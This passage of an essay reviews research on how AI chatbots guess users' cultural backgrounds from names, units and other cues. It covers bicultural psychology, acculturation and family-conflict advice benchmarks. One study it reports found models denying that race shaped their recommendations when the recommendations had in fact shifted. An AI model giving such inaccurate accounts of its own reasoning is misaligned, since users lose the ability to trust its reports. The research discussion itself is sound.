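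The right temperature unit depends on where the oven is. The model could use the same sum with the oven's location in place of B. If the mention of the landlord made Chicago 95% likely and Pune 5%, the probability of a Celsius answer would fall to about 0.10. When the same woman bakes in her mother's kitchen in Pune, Celsius is right again, although her background hasn't changed.

The term P(y | X, B) still includes the conversation, so a careful model could take the landlord into account, and B could include "Indian living in the United States". The restriction comes from the test's design. All the cues in a conversation belong to one country, that country determines the correct unit, and the guessing task requires the model to name one country. Ten countries would give 90 further combinations of origin and residence, and even the right combination would not show which kitchen she is standing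 in.

Miao and colleagues warn that heavy personalisation may ignore the nuances of bicultural people, who have absorbed two cultures and can act by either, but they didn't test any. The instruction that worked best in their experiment might even harm the woman in Chicago, because it makes the model settle on a background and fit the answer to it. A model can easily give an oven temperature in both units, as in "180 °C (350 °F)", but it can rarely cover both cultures so briefly when the question is about weddings or parents.

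### Mixed units and people who had moved

A whole country can also mix conventions. British road signs show miles, while people in Britain often prefer metres for shorter lengths, so Miao and colleagues left the UK out of the questions about distance and room size. They kept it for temperature, speed and price, where one unit clearly prevails. That is reasonable in a test that needs one correct answer per country, but many people with two cultures also use different conventions for different subjects. The woman in Chicago may bake in Fahrenheit and take her child's temperature in Celsius, and no single label would predict both.

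The study did involve people who had moved, but as annotators. To check that the cues were clear, the researchers recruited people who had lived in one of the ten countries for at least five of the past 15 years. Most of them now lived in the United States or the UK, so many were answering for a country they had left. They first answered easy questions about that country's celebrities, to bring the place to mind, and then played the part of the chatbot. They gave the expected unit in about 91% of the conversations written for their country. In a smaller set with American cues, they gave the American unit 75% of the time. Several annotators surprised the researchers by using traditional units for room size, the Japanese *jō* and the Korean *pyeong*.

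The researchers discarded the work of annotators who had plainly not done the task, including some who used only the units of the country where they now lived. This was fair, because the task was to suit the imagined user. But an annotator who answers in miles after years in London may be reflecting how migrants come to measure things, and the test had no way to count that.

### Names that fit several countries

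A name is often the first cue a chatbot receives, and the chatbot may store it. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI analysis that found the user's name was the most common item in ChatGPT's memory, which carries facts from one conversation to the next. A cultural guess based on a name could therefore affect the chatbot's advice for months.

Pawar and colleagues tested 900 popular first names from Facebook data, 30 from each of 30 countries. They gave four open models a line such as "My name is Takashi", followed by a question about food, clothing or traditions that mentioned no culture. Another model judged whether the first suggestion in each answer assumed a particular culture. Its judgments matched those of human annotators on 91% of a sample of 300 answers. Because models favour some cultures even when given no name, the researchers subtracted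 that default from each result.

Adding a name raised the average share of answers that presumed a culture from 0.1% to 5% for questions about clothing and from 6% to 10% for questions about traditions. The effect was strongest for names from East Asia, Russia and India. For Swiss, Canadian and Swedish names, some models gave fewer suggestions from the matching country than they did without a name. Most answers remained general for most names.

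Many names belong to more than one country. Answers to users called Maria leaned towards Mexico in 11.5% of cases, the United States in 9.1% and Italy in 9.0%, but towards Portugal in only 0.8%. For James, the figures were 12.2% for the United States and 0.6% for Canada. Pawar and colleagues call it *flattening* when a model treats a name shared by several cultures as though it belonged to the dominant one.

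They also directly asked the models to list all the countries a name might come from and then choose one. For 92.5% of the Canadian names, the model listed Canada but chose another country, usually the United States. The figure was 55% for British and Brazilian names and 20% for Italian ones. The models assigned many Mexican and Peruvian names to Spain.

This is partly ordinary probability. The United States has about eight times as many people as Canada, so it is the better guess for a James if the model may guess only once. A model that always guessed this way would be right more often than not, but wrong about every Canadian. The list was more useful because it included the possibility that the user would recognise, which was lost when the model had to name one country.

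*Misattribution* is a different mistake, in which the name does point to one country but the person grew up in another, as the nurse's daughter in Hamburg did. Pawar and colleagues say it is likely to affect migrants, diaspora communities and multicultural families, and argue that repeated assumptions of this kind can feel like a series of small insults. Their experiment could not show how often this happens, because it involved no real users and assigned each name to the country that supplied it. A guess of "Indian" for the daughter would have counted as correct.

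### Asian students with Western first names

Some people have names that reflect two cultures. Chinese families in the United States and Hong Kong often choose a Western first name and keep their Chinese surname, so a pupil may be Emily Wang at school while her grandparents call her by another name.

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025), in *Name of Thrones*, examined how combining first names and surnames from different groups affects a model's expectations. They generated 45,000 full names from Chinese, Indian, Thai, Hispanic and white American first names and surnames, including 20,000 that paired a white American first name with a surname from one of the other groups. They asked GPT-4o-mini to predict each student's marks in mathematics, hourly pay as a research assistant and chance of becoming a chief executive. The model had only the name to go on, so any difference between groups came from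 the name.

Chinese names received the highest predicted school marks in the main comparison and Thai names the lowest, with white American names in the middle. The predicted marks for the three Asian groups changed as follows when the first name was Western:

| Surname | Boys, Asian first name | Boys, Western first name | Girls, Asian first name | Girls, Western first name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
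| Chinese | 86.1 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| Indian | 83.2 | 81.7 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| Thai | 80.8 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 84.3 |

A Western first name raised the prediction for Thai girls and lowered it for Chinese boys and Indian students. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo suggest that a Western first name weakens the stereotype the full name would trigger. That would help students who face an unfavourable stereotype, but a Chinese boy would lose the presumption that he is good at mathematics.

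These differences are small, and some may be noise. The prediction for Thai boys with Thai first names was 79.2 in the main comparison and 80.8 in this one, a larger difference than most in the table. The gain for Thai names is the most credible result, because Llama 3.2 showed it too. That model refused most of the requests, but it predicted higher competition scores and better pay for Thai surnames when the first name was Western. Teachers would normally have a student's work as well as a name, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect would remain if that work were included.

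The script a name is written in can also affect what a model predicts about a person. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI*, compared names from nine ethnic groups in Latin letters with the same names in Chinese or Thai script. When GPT-4o-mini was given instructions in Thai and names in Thai script, it ranked Chinese names sixth for predicted mathematical ability. It ranked them first when the names were in Latin letters. DeepSeek-V3's mathematics rankings hardly changed. If a student writes her name in one script to her family and in another to her school, the same model could therefore make different predictions about her ability.

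### What guessing saves the user

There is still a good case for guessing. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent seven chatbots about 120,000 artificial requests for advice on American universities and neighbourhoods. Some requests stated the user's race, some contained an indirect sign of it, such as dialect or a reference to an organisation associated with one group, and some gave no sign of it.

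White users received much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race. Black, Hispanic and Asian users had to reveal more before the chatbots suggested places where more people of their own group lived or studied. A chatbot that never infers anything therefore leaves the extra explaining to the people furthest from its default. If the nurse in Hamburg has talked to a chatbot for months about her mother's prayers and her German tax return, she could reasonably be annoyed at having to introduce herself again before it suggests a dish for Diwali with ingredients from a German supermarket.

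Guessing a user's culture is reasonable for recipes and units, since the user notices a mistake at once and loses little by it. It is a poor basis for advice on where to live. Kantharuban and colleagues measured success by the share of residents or students from the user's own group, which may not be what the user wants. A Black student choosing a university, for example, may care mostly about the physics department. The law also limits some inferences about ethnic origin and religion.

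A guess is easier to accept if the user can find out about it. After each set of recommendations, the researchers had the user ask whether race had influenced the suggestions. When the request contained only indirect signs of race, the models answered yes in at most 7.7% of cases, yet many of the recommendations they defended as neutral had shifted. For example, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet denied any influence, the neighbourhoods it had suggested to Black users were 17.1% Black on average, compared with 12.5% for requests with no sign of race.

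Newer models have replaced all seven, so these numbers are out of date. The underlying difficulty may last longer, because a model's reply to the follow-up is newly generated text and need not match whatever shaped the first answer. Users who want to know what a chatbot assumed about them would do better if it stated the scope of its first answer.

### When users say who they are

If a chatbot guesses wrongly, the user can try to correct it by stating the facts. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested how well such a statement counters stereotypes. In their simulated conversations, a user gave an age, gender, race or social class at the start and then asked for advice over six rounds. In some conversations, the user mentioned foods, hobbies and character traits stereotypical of another group. For example, a man might ask about clothing design, or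 a white user might say that miso soup was a favourite food.

The team examined three small open models using their answers and *probes*, simple classifiers that read a user attribute from a model's internal state. The stereotypes had a large effect when users said nothing about themselves. After conversations about stereotypically Asian interests, the probe for Gemma 2 classified 98.8% of users as Asian, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations.

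Stating an identity reduced the effect but didn't always remove it. For white users, non-binary users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe for Gemma still pointed to the stereotyped group more often than to the stated one. The probe for Llama 3.1 matched most stated identities but gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases.

Users would have found this hard to notice, because the models hardly ever named the stereotyped group when asked directly, "What is my race?" Requests that drew on identity without mentioning it revealed more. For gender, Gemma mentioned the stereotyped group in 8% to 26% more of its answers to such requests than it did after neutral conversations.

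The identity statement in these tests always came first, before the mention of miso soup. Neplenbroek and colleagues didn't test what happens when a user notices a stereotype and objects to it. That user's position is somewhat different, and perhaps stronger, because the correction is the latest thing in the conversation.

They could correct the models' assumptions by adding a pattern derived from the probe to the model's internal state, which pushed it towards the identity the user had given. This worked well for all three models, but it failed when the user had given no identity and the aim was to make the model assume nothing. The models then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often when answering indirect questions.

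The remedy also assumes that a user belongs to one group. Each simulated user had a single race, so the researchers treated any interest linked to another race as misleading. That is fair to a white user who likes miso soup, because pushing the model firmly towards the stated group would keep a stereotype out of its answers. But if a user has a Japanese mother and a white American father and mentioned only one of them in the first message, the soup may be a good clue, and the same push would leave half of the user's background out of the answers.

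### Different cues, different conclusions

Most of these experiments rely on one kind of cue, so their results may reflect the cue as much as the group it signals. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this on models including GPT-5.2, using 14.8 million requests for advice on health, pay and the law. They signalled that a user was Black or white, male or female, through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an outright statement.

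For each kind of cue, the researchers recorded how the answers differed from those to the same question without any cue, then checked whether the differences followed the same pattern across questions. The pattern depended more on how a user revealed their race than on which race it was. The average correlation was about 0.66 between different cues for the same race, and about 0.98 between Black and white users when the kind of cue was the same.

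Conclusions about bias were just as unstable. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, the model appeared to favour Black users when judged by one cue and white users when judged by another. In about a third of cases, an auditor who relied on a single cue would have reached a different conclusion about the direction of racial bias from the one most cues supported.

Wording can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't assign the user to a group. OLMo 2 never classified a user as Black on the basis of African American English, yet of the three models, its answers differed most between that dialect and standard English. An instruction not to guess a user's background therefore wouldn't necessarily remove these differences.

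In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six kinds of persona cue in seven models. The cues' effects were highly correlated overall but differed enough to change findings about bias. They advise particular caution with very explicit cues, which real users seldom give.

Both studies compared cues for the same group, one at a time. A migrant usually gives several cues at once, and they conflict. The nurse has an Indian name and a German telephone number, and she habitually writes in English. The student names come closest to her case in this research, because a first name and a surname could point to different groups, but they came with no other cues. Nobody has shown which cue a model follows when a whole conversation points to two countries. Tonneau and colleagues' results suggest that the answer could vary by model and subject.

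### Peoples on both sides of a border

Belonging to two countries is part of some communities' identity. Sun and colleagues, who studied nine peoples on China's south-western border, call the tendency to give such a people a single nationality *identity ossification*. In one case, a model confirmed that the Hani in China and the Akha in Thailand share a culture, but when asked separately for an open-ended account of that culture, it denied any connection across the border.

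The researchers drew up a reference card for each people from ethnographic, historical and linguistic sources, then asked each of two models for 11 accounts of each people in English and 11 in Chinese. Of the 396 accounts, 130 (33%) showed at least one of five forms of ossification. One form presents the people mainly as a Chinese national minority, and another mentions relatives abroad only in passing. Both models did worse in Chinese. The rates given earlier were 10% for GPT-5.1 in English and 63% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in Chinese, and the totals imply an average of about 29% for the other two combinations.

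Missing knowledge does not seem to be the main reason. A judging model scored each account from 4 to 12 for how well it represented the people's ties across the border. DeepSeek's accounts averaged 8.50 when it had confirmed the relevant tie in a yes-or-no question and 8.35 when it had not, a difference well within chance. Three other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed no significant difference either. However, DeepSeek's yes-or-no answers in Chinese were not very stable. When the researchers asked each question three times, only 72% of the questions got the same answer every time. This inconsistency would make it harder to detect any real link between DeepSeek's knowledge of a tie and how well its accounts represented it.

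The models in CAPRI did something similar when they recognised a French user and then answered in Fahrenheit. Telling them to work out the user's background first largely fixed this, because the right conclusion was a single country. For the Akha, the same instruction would help only if the model could conclude that the background is both Chinese and Thai, and then keep both in its answer.

Sun and colleagues suspect that official categories explain part of the difference between languages. China recognises all nine peoples among its 56 official ethnic groups, so a model writing about them in Chinese has a national label available. The researchers propose repeating the test with the Sami, the Kurds and the Rohingya, whose relations with surrounding states are quite different. If the single-nation story appeared there too, Chinese administrative history could not be the whole explanation.

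## Experiments on how bicultural people switch between cultures

Most tests of how models handle names and other cues give each imagined user one background, which stays the same throughout the conversation. But in some psychology experiments, the same bicultural people reasoned in a more Chinese or a more American way depending on which pictures they had just seen. Psychologists who study this call it *cultural frame switching*. If they are right, a chatbot could identify both of a user's cultures but not which one was shaping her thinking when she asked her question.

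### Why is one fish in front?

The best-known account, *Multicultural Minds* (2000) by Hong, Morris, Chiu and Benet-Martínez, starts from a difference in how people explain behaviour. In earlier studies, Americans tended to cite something inside the actor, such as character (an *internal attribution*), while people in China more often cited circumstances or other people (an *external attribution*).

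Hong and colleagues studied students in Hong Kong, which had recently been a British colony. They showed some students American icons, such as Superman and the US Capitol, and others Chinese icons, such as the Monkey King. The students then looked at a picture of one fish swimming ahead of a group and explained why it was there. "It is leading the others" is an internal explanation, and "the others are chasing it" is an external one. Students who had seen the American icons leaned more towards internal explanations than those who had seen the Chinese icons.

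Hong and Chiu had published similar experiments with another colleague in 1997, and *Are Hong Kongese still bicultural?* (Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales, 2025) reports the results. On a 12-point scale, students' confidence in the internal explanation averaged 6.28 after Chinese pictures, 6.74 after neutral ones and 7.22 after American ones. When students wrote their own explanations, 52% gave an internal one after Chinese pictures, 72% after neutral pictures and 84% after American pictures.

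In this theory, the process is like a bilingual person changing languages to suit a listener. A culture's way of thinking guides a person only if they have learned it, something has recently brought it to mind, and it fits the task. In a 2003 experiment, the pictures made a difference only when the leading fish was a different colour from the rest, which made the contrast between individual and group obvious.

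### When a reminder has the opposite effect

Some bicultural people move away from the culture they are reminded of. *Negotiating biculturalism* (Benet-Martínez, Leu and colleagues, 2002) reports three studies with Chinese Americans who differed in *bicultural identity integration*, the degree to which people see their two cultures as compatible. Those who saw them as compatible gave more external explanations after Chinese cues and more internal ones after American cues, while those who saw them as opposed did the reverse. Cues unrelated to culture did not produce this pattern.

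Huynh, Nguyen and Benet-Martínez (2011) suggest in *Bicultural Identity Integration* that this may happen because people who think of their cultures as opposites link them so closely that a reminder of one brings up the other. They also distinguish two parts of integration that are only weakly related, *harmony* (the absence of felt conflict between the cultures) and *blendedness* (the sense of having one combined culture). For example, a woman can keep one culture at home and the other at work without feeling any conflict. People who report discrimination or difficulties with the language tend to report less harmony, though these correlations don't show which causes which.

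Whether the cue is positive or negative also matters. Cheng, Lee and Benet-Martinez (2006), in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Cultural Frame Switching*, found the usual pattern with positive cues and the opposite with negative ones. After negative cues, people who saw their cultures as compatible moved away from the cued culture, and people who saw them as conflicting moved towards it. Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *Cross-cultural management and bicultural identity integration*, tested Taiwanese managers who had worked or lived abroad, and extended the method from explanations to decisions about pay. Only managers with well-integrated identities responded to the cues in the expected direction.

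Suppose two cousins grew up in Hamburg with parents from Delhi, share a surname and had similar schooling. Each asks a chatbot how to split the cost of a holiday with friends, and the chatbot begins with a remark about generosity in Indian families. One cousin, who finds her two cultures easy to combine, may start to think about the question that way. The other, who finds them harder to combine, may insist more firmly on a strict German split than if the chatbot had not mentioned India. The chatbot could not work out which cousin it was talking to from their names, addresses or even family histories.

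This is an extrapolation, because the experiments measured explanations and pay decisions, not what advice people want. A user who mentions Diwali has also chosen the cue herself, whereas the experimenters chose it for the participants. But a chatbot that adapts its answer to a guessed culture is supplying its own cue, which the user may not welcome.

Asking users once, at sign-up, how compatible they find their cultures would not solve this. In four experiments, *Managing two cultural identities* found that integration can change with the situation. People's integration scores rose when a task led them to attend to the whole of something instead of its details.

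### Replications in Hong Kong and mainland China

How much to trust these findings depends on whether the pictures really have an effect. Oyserman and Lee (2008) pooled experiments that had brought individualism or collectivism to mind in various ways. They found moderate effects on how people think and relate to others, and small effects on values and on how people see themselves. Users' questions to chatbots are closer to questions about values than to judgments about fish, so even this favourable evidence suggests modest effects where they would matter most.

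If researchers ran small studies, tried several analyses and published the ones that worked, averaging the results preserves the bias. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) makes this objection to a different meta-analysis, which covers priming research in general.

Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales avoided much of this problem by registering their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. They ran six experiments with 2,671 people in Hong Kong, some with students and others with adults aged up to 65. They tried the original pictures and newer ones, materials in English and in Chinese, and a fish picture with a clearly distinct leader. None of the six experiments produced the predicted effect. In one experiment, and among the classroom students in another, people who had seen Chinese pictures were more confident in the internal explanation, the opposite of the prediction.

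When the six experiments were pooled, the Chinese and Western groups differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which was in the wrong direction and indistinguishable from zero. The original difference was 0.38. For the explanations that people wrote themselves, the pooled difference was 0.04, compared with 0.72 originally.

If some people move towards a cue and others away from it, the two reactions could cancel out in the average. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales checked whether people with a stronger Chinese or Western side reacted differently, and found no support for this. But the reversal that Benet-Martínez and colleagues reported depended on how compatible people felt their two cultures were, which is different from how strong each side is, so this check doesn't directly test it.

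They think Hong Kong has probably changed, and that the original results were unlikely to be false positives. The share of people aged 18 to 29 who identified as Chinese in a broad sense fell from 31.6% in 1997 to 8.1% in 2021. The pictures may also be out of date, since young people in Hong Kong may no longer recognise Mr. Bean.

Another study makes the first of these explanations harder to accept. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*, showed American, Chinese or neutral pictures to 107 students in Hong Kong. The explanations given by students who saw American pictures differed from those given by students who saw Chinese pictures by about 1.5 standard deviations, which is a very large difference. The overall effect was stronger than in either of the original experiments. The difference was about 1.1 standard deviations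 among 272 students in mainland China. The pictures made no reliable difference to the explanations given by 258 mainland adults born before the country began opening up in 1978.

The older group was useful because, if the pictures had changed everyone's answers, the images themselves might have been responsible rather than familiarity with two cultures. But degrees were also far more common among the students than in the older group. Wang and colleagues did not preregister the work, and the Hong Kong sample was small. They asked ten questions about the fish, while Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales used one scale and one written answer. They also had participants name the country each picture stood for, which may have made the study's purpose easier to guess.

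The six preregistered experiments deserve more weight, and they leave the effect of the pictures in doubt. They didn't study migrants, so the question remains open for that group. The reversal among people with conflicting identities comes from the same kind of experiment, so it is best treated as a plausible possibility. This evidence doesn't show that bicultural people never switch. *The impact of cultural frame switching on wellbeing* (2025), a systematic review, also uses "cultural frame switching" for adjustments of speech, appearance and behaviour, and similar changes are familiar from everyday life, such as when a colleague speaks differently on a call from her grandmother.

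The age at which people encounter their second culture may also affect whether they switch. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Martin and Shao in which people who grew up with two cultures explained behaviour the same way whichever culture the cues came from, while people who encountered the second culture later switched. By that account, the nurse who moved from Delhi to Hamburg as an adult would switch more than her Hamburg-born daughter, who might have a single mixed way of thinking. The Hong Kong students in Wang and colleagues' own study may be a counterexample, because they had lived with both cultures from an early age and still switched.

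### Berry's four strategies

Other research asks how people arrange their lives between two cultures over years. The psychologist John Berry classified migrants by two questions: whether they want to keep their heritage culture, and whether they want to take part in the wider society. The answers give four *acculturation strategies*:

| | Takes part in the wider society | Keeps apart from it |
|---|---|---|
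| **Keeps the heritage culture** | Integration | Separation |
| **Gives it up** | Assimilation | Marginalisation |

In Berry's terms, the nurse is integrated if she keeps up her family's customs and also sings in a Hamburg choir, and assimilated if she gives up the customs but stays in the choir.

One objection is that people don't follow a single strategy in every part of life. Someone can be equally fluent in two languages, hold her parents' views on family and think of herself only as American. She would be integrated in language, separated in family values and assimilated in identity. A chatbot that stored only one of these labels would be wrong about her in the other two areas.

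Much also depends on whether the host society accepts newcomers, though the word "strategy" suggests a free choice. A 2006 comparison of young immigrants by Phinney, Berry, Vedder and Liebkind found that those who identified more with their ethnic group also tended to identify slightly more with the nation in the United States (a correlation of 0.15) and New Zealand (0.32). In Germany (−0.28) and the Netherlands (−0.27), a stronger ethnic identity went with a weaker national one. The countries had received different groups of immigrants, so the host societies' attitudes can't explain the whole contrast. Still, an immigrant's attachment to India could be weak evidence of distance from the host country if they live in Hamburg, but not if they live in Auckland.

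Integration also covers people with quite different experiences. Bicultural people who find their cultures compatible endorse integration about as much as those who find them opposed, although the experiments suggest that the two groups may react to the same cultural reminder in opposite ways. Critics have also doubted that many people truly reject both cultures, since a teenager who scores low on both scales may just care more about other things, such as football.

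Morris, Chiu and Liu (2015), in *Polycultural Psychology*, object to treating cultures as separate wholes. They argue that people take up parts of several traditions, and that the traditions influence one another. Their account fits many ordinary questions better than Berry's table does, because knowing that the nurse is "integrated" would not settle whether a chatbot should suggest 101 euros in an envelope.

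### Migrants' values between origin and destination

If a chatbot can't tell which of two cultures a user is drawing on, it might aim somewhere between them. Survey research gives this some support. *Muslim Integration into Western Cultures* (Inglehart and Norris, 2009) found that the basic social values of Muslim migrants in Western countries fell, on average, about midway between those of people in Muslim-majority countries and those of people in the Western countries.

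That result is evidence against the belief that migrants' values never change. But the data come from a single point in time, and people who emigrate may have differed from their neighbours before they left. Inglehart and Norris interpret the pattern as a sign that migrants gradually absorb the host culture. Confirming this would require surveys of the same people over time.

An average in the middle can also combine very different groups. Suppose acceptance of divorce averages 3 out of 10 in the country of origin, 9 in the destination and 6 among the migrants. Every migrant might be at 6, or half might be at 3 and half at 9. In the second case, an answer pitched at 6 would suit none of them. Zhong and colleagues found that models portray individuals as too typical of their group, which is a reason not to use such averages for personal advice.

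Values also change at different speeds. Mesoudi, Magid and Hussain (2016), in *How Do People Become W.E.I.R.D.?*, tested 286 residents of East London, including first- and second-generation British Bangladeshis and people whose parents had grown up in Britain. Individualism and explaining people's behaviour by their character seemed to spread mainly through influences outside the family, such as the mass media. Collectivism and explaining behaviour by circumstances also depended on contact with family, which would help explain why the second generation had moved only partly towards British norms in these two respects. So a user born in London could value independence about as much as her classmates do but feel about as close to relatives as her parents do.

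Holding both sets of values at once may be uncomfortable. Huynh and colleagues report that Vietnamese Americans who endorsed only one culture's values saw more harmony between their cultures than those who endorsed both. Some norms, such as arranging marriages and letting people choose their own spouses, can hardly be combined.

A culture of origin changes after people emigrate. Huynh and colleagues give British Indian culture as an example of a *hybrid*, a new culture that grows out of two others and differs from both. Its best-known dish, chicken tikka masala, is a recent invention. The country that migrants left also keeps changing. If Wang and colleagues are right about the two generations in mainland China, someone who emigrated in the 1980s left a society where American symbols meant much less than they do to students now.

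These examples show that diaspora and homeland customs can diverge, but not how fast or on which subjects. The possibility still matters for a chatbot that learned about India mostly from recent Indian sources. If the nurse's daughter asks what to wear to a cousin's engagement party in Hamburg, the chatbot might accurately describe current fashion in Delhi, while her aunts still go by what was proper when they left India. A useful answer would reflect the customs of Indian families in Hamburg, which neither a German nor an Indian national survey describes.

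### Moral dilemmas in a foreign language

Many migrants use a second language every day, and that alone may affect some of their moral judgments. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) used a dilemma in which a runaway train is about to kill five people. The only way to stop it is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path, which kills him. In their larger experiment, with 725 native speakers of Spanish or English, 18% chose to push him when they read the dilemma in their own language and 44% when they read it in the other language.

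Spanish-speaking societies tend to be more collectivist than English-speaking ones, so the Spanish text might have brought a concern for the common good to mind, much as the pictures were supposed to do in Hong Kong. Costa and colleagues could test this because they had both groups read both languages:

| Language of the dilemma | Native Spanish speakers who would push | Native English speakers who would push |
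|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 19% | 40% |
| English | 47% | 18% |

Each group was more willing to push the man when using its foreign language, whichever language that was, so the culture associated with the language can't explain the effect. Confused readers answering at random don't explain it well either. In a milder version of the dilemma, where pulling a switch diverts the train towards one person, about 80% chose to pull it in both languages. Guessing would have moved that figure closer to 50%.

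Costa and colleagues think a foreign language dulls the emotional reaction to pushing someone. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found that a foreign language weakened emotions in both dilemmas but changed answers only in the footbridge dilemma, and that the weaker emotions did not account for the change. They propose instead that a foreign language makes social and moral norms come to mind less easily. If so, a migrant who writes in her second language could be slightly less guided by the norms she learned as a child, even though she still holds them.

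Later work has made the effect look smaller and narrower. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined 46 samples with 9,672 people and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. The effect was 0.32 for personal dilemmas, which involve harming someone directly, as in the footbridge dilemma, and it was unreliable for everyday moral judgments. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes the effect as very small even in personal dilemmas. In two preregistered experiments, German participants answered much the same way in German and in English.

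Researchers also disagree about whether proficiency changes the effect. Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, confirmed the effect for footbridge dilemmas and found that more proficient speakers were less likely to choose the sacrifice. Circi and Russo (2021), in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, found that proficiency made no difference but the similarity of the two languages did. If Stankovic and colleagues are right, the effect would fade as a migrant became more proficient in the language.

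The nurse's question about whether to bring her mother to Hamburg is closer to the everyday judgments for which Zhu and colleagues found no reliable effect than to the dilemma of whether to push a stranger off a bridge, so there is little reason to expect her to decide differently in German than in Hindi. If her German messages did sound more detached, a chatbot shouldn't take this as a sign that she had adopted German values, because she might just be writing in a language she learned as an adult.

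## Advice on family and social conflict between two cultures

Suppose the nurse does bring her mother to Hamburg. The old woman can't be left alone at night, and the nurse works night shifts, so she tells her 27-year-old daughter to give up her flat across the city and move back home. The daughter doesn't want to. Before Sunday lunch with her parents, she asks a chatbot, in German, how to say no to her mother.

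A user who grew up with the norms of both cultures hardly needs either set explained to her, but the advice she gets will depend a good deal on which set the chatbot treats as the default.

### Three answers to the daughter

Advice based on personal autonomy treats the flat as her own business. On this view, she should decide and say so plainly, without a long list of reasons, since her mother would only argue with them. She might say, "I'm not moving back. I know you're disappointed, but I've decided." This is clear, but it doesn't address who will sit with her grandmother at night.

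An adviser who starts from family obligation assumes that her grandmother's care is partly her job and considers only how much she can manage. The adviser might suggest that she talk to an aunt first, blame her working hours, and offer some help before she refuses anything. Or the adviser might tell her that six months at home is not much to ask, which would not help her, because she wanted to know how to refuse.

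A chatbot could also name both norms and separate her mother's demand from the need behind it. Somebody has to be in the house at night, but it doesn't have to be her every night. She could say, "I can't move back, but I don't want Nani to be alone either. I'll come on Tuesdays and Fridays, and I'll help you find a carer for the other nights." This answer also rests on a guess, because she never said she wanted to help. And it can easily turn into a short lecture on German and Indian families that leaves her with nothing to say on Sunday.

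Leading models tend to give advice that favours personal autonomy over family. The dilemmas in Jeripity Venkata's study included one about an eldest child with a job offer abroad and ageing parents who needed support. On scales from 1 to 5, an AI judge gave the models' advice an average of about 4.6 for personal autonomy and 2.8 for family orientation.

The daughter could change the advice by saying where she is from, but she could reasonably give either of two answers. On the main scale, where 5 puts the individual first, the advice averaged 3.05 when an English prompt included "I am from India" and 4.40 when it included "I am from Germany". The judges were also told the country, so their expectations may explain part of the difference.

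Jeripity Venkata also compared the models' advice with national survey answers and found it 0.76 points more individualist on average, with the largest gaps on women's careers and arranged marriage. The one clear exception was a question about contradicting a manager, on which the models were more deferential than the surveys predicted. The size of the average gap is doubtful because some of the national benchmarks lie at the very end of the scale. If that were the survey's own scale, a country's average could be there only if every respondent had given the same extreme answer.

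*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) supports the same conclusion. People judge breaking a law quite differently when someone does it for a parent rather than a stranger. Many models change their judgment less, or do so inconsistently.

### PACT: the local norm or the person's preference

The daughter's problem is partly a conflict between what her family expects and what she wants. *Whose Norms?* (2026) presents PACT, a test built around conflicts of this kind. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea took about 6,600 social situations from two existing collections of cultural norms and had GPT-4o write a plausible personal preference that went against each norm. In one situation, a visitor from Niger at an American restaurant can either tip 15% to 20% or round the bill to the nearest dollar.

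Each situation has an actor, who must decide what to do, and a receiver, whose country determines the local norm. The researchers varied the age and gender of both people and whether the actor came from the same country as the receiver, a nearby one or a distant one. This produced 318,720 versions. They also varied whether only the actor, only the receiver or both preferred to depart from the norm. The model had to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference.

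The six models differed enormously. The table shows how often each one allowed the preference, in per cent, with and without an instruction to balance cultural norms and personal preferences:

| Model | No such instruction | Told to balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 36 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 16 | 24 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 14 | 13 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 1 |

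Mistral followed the norm even when both people would have preferred not to. This would be like telling the daughter to move home even though her mother privately did not want that either. The instruction to balance made little difference except to DeepSeek, perhaps because the test allowed only two answers, so a model could not propose a compromise such as the daughter spending Tuesdays and Fridays with her mother.

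These results seem to contradict the finding that models favour the individual, but the tests are very different. PACT mostly concerns etiquette, such as meals and visits, and its prompt sets a norm directly against a preference. Most of the models it tested are small, though larger ones showed similar patterns. A model could easily favour the norm when it tells a guest to finish the food on the plate and favour the individual when it tells a daughter to keep her flat.

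Borah and colleagues found that country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. Models allowed preferences more readily in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings, and followed the norm more in South Asian, East Asian and Middle Eastern ones. They were strictest when both people came from the same country, and gave foreigners more leeway. Borah and colleagues warn that these patterns may reflect stereotypes in the training data as much as anything true of those countries.

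So if a model treats the daughter as an Indian dealing with an Indian mother, it may apply the norm to her more strictly than if it treats her as a German. Like the earlier tests, PACT assigns each person one country, so it can't show how a model would respond to a German-born woman and her mother from Delhi.

Models were more willing to allow preferences that concerned identity, health or plain speaking than ones based on comfort, habit or convenience. She might therefore get more support if she says "I sleep badly at my parents' house and it makes me ill" than if she says "I'm used to living alone", even if both are true.

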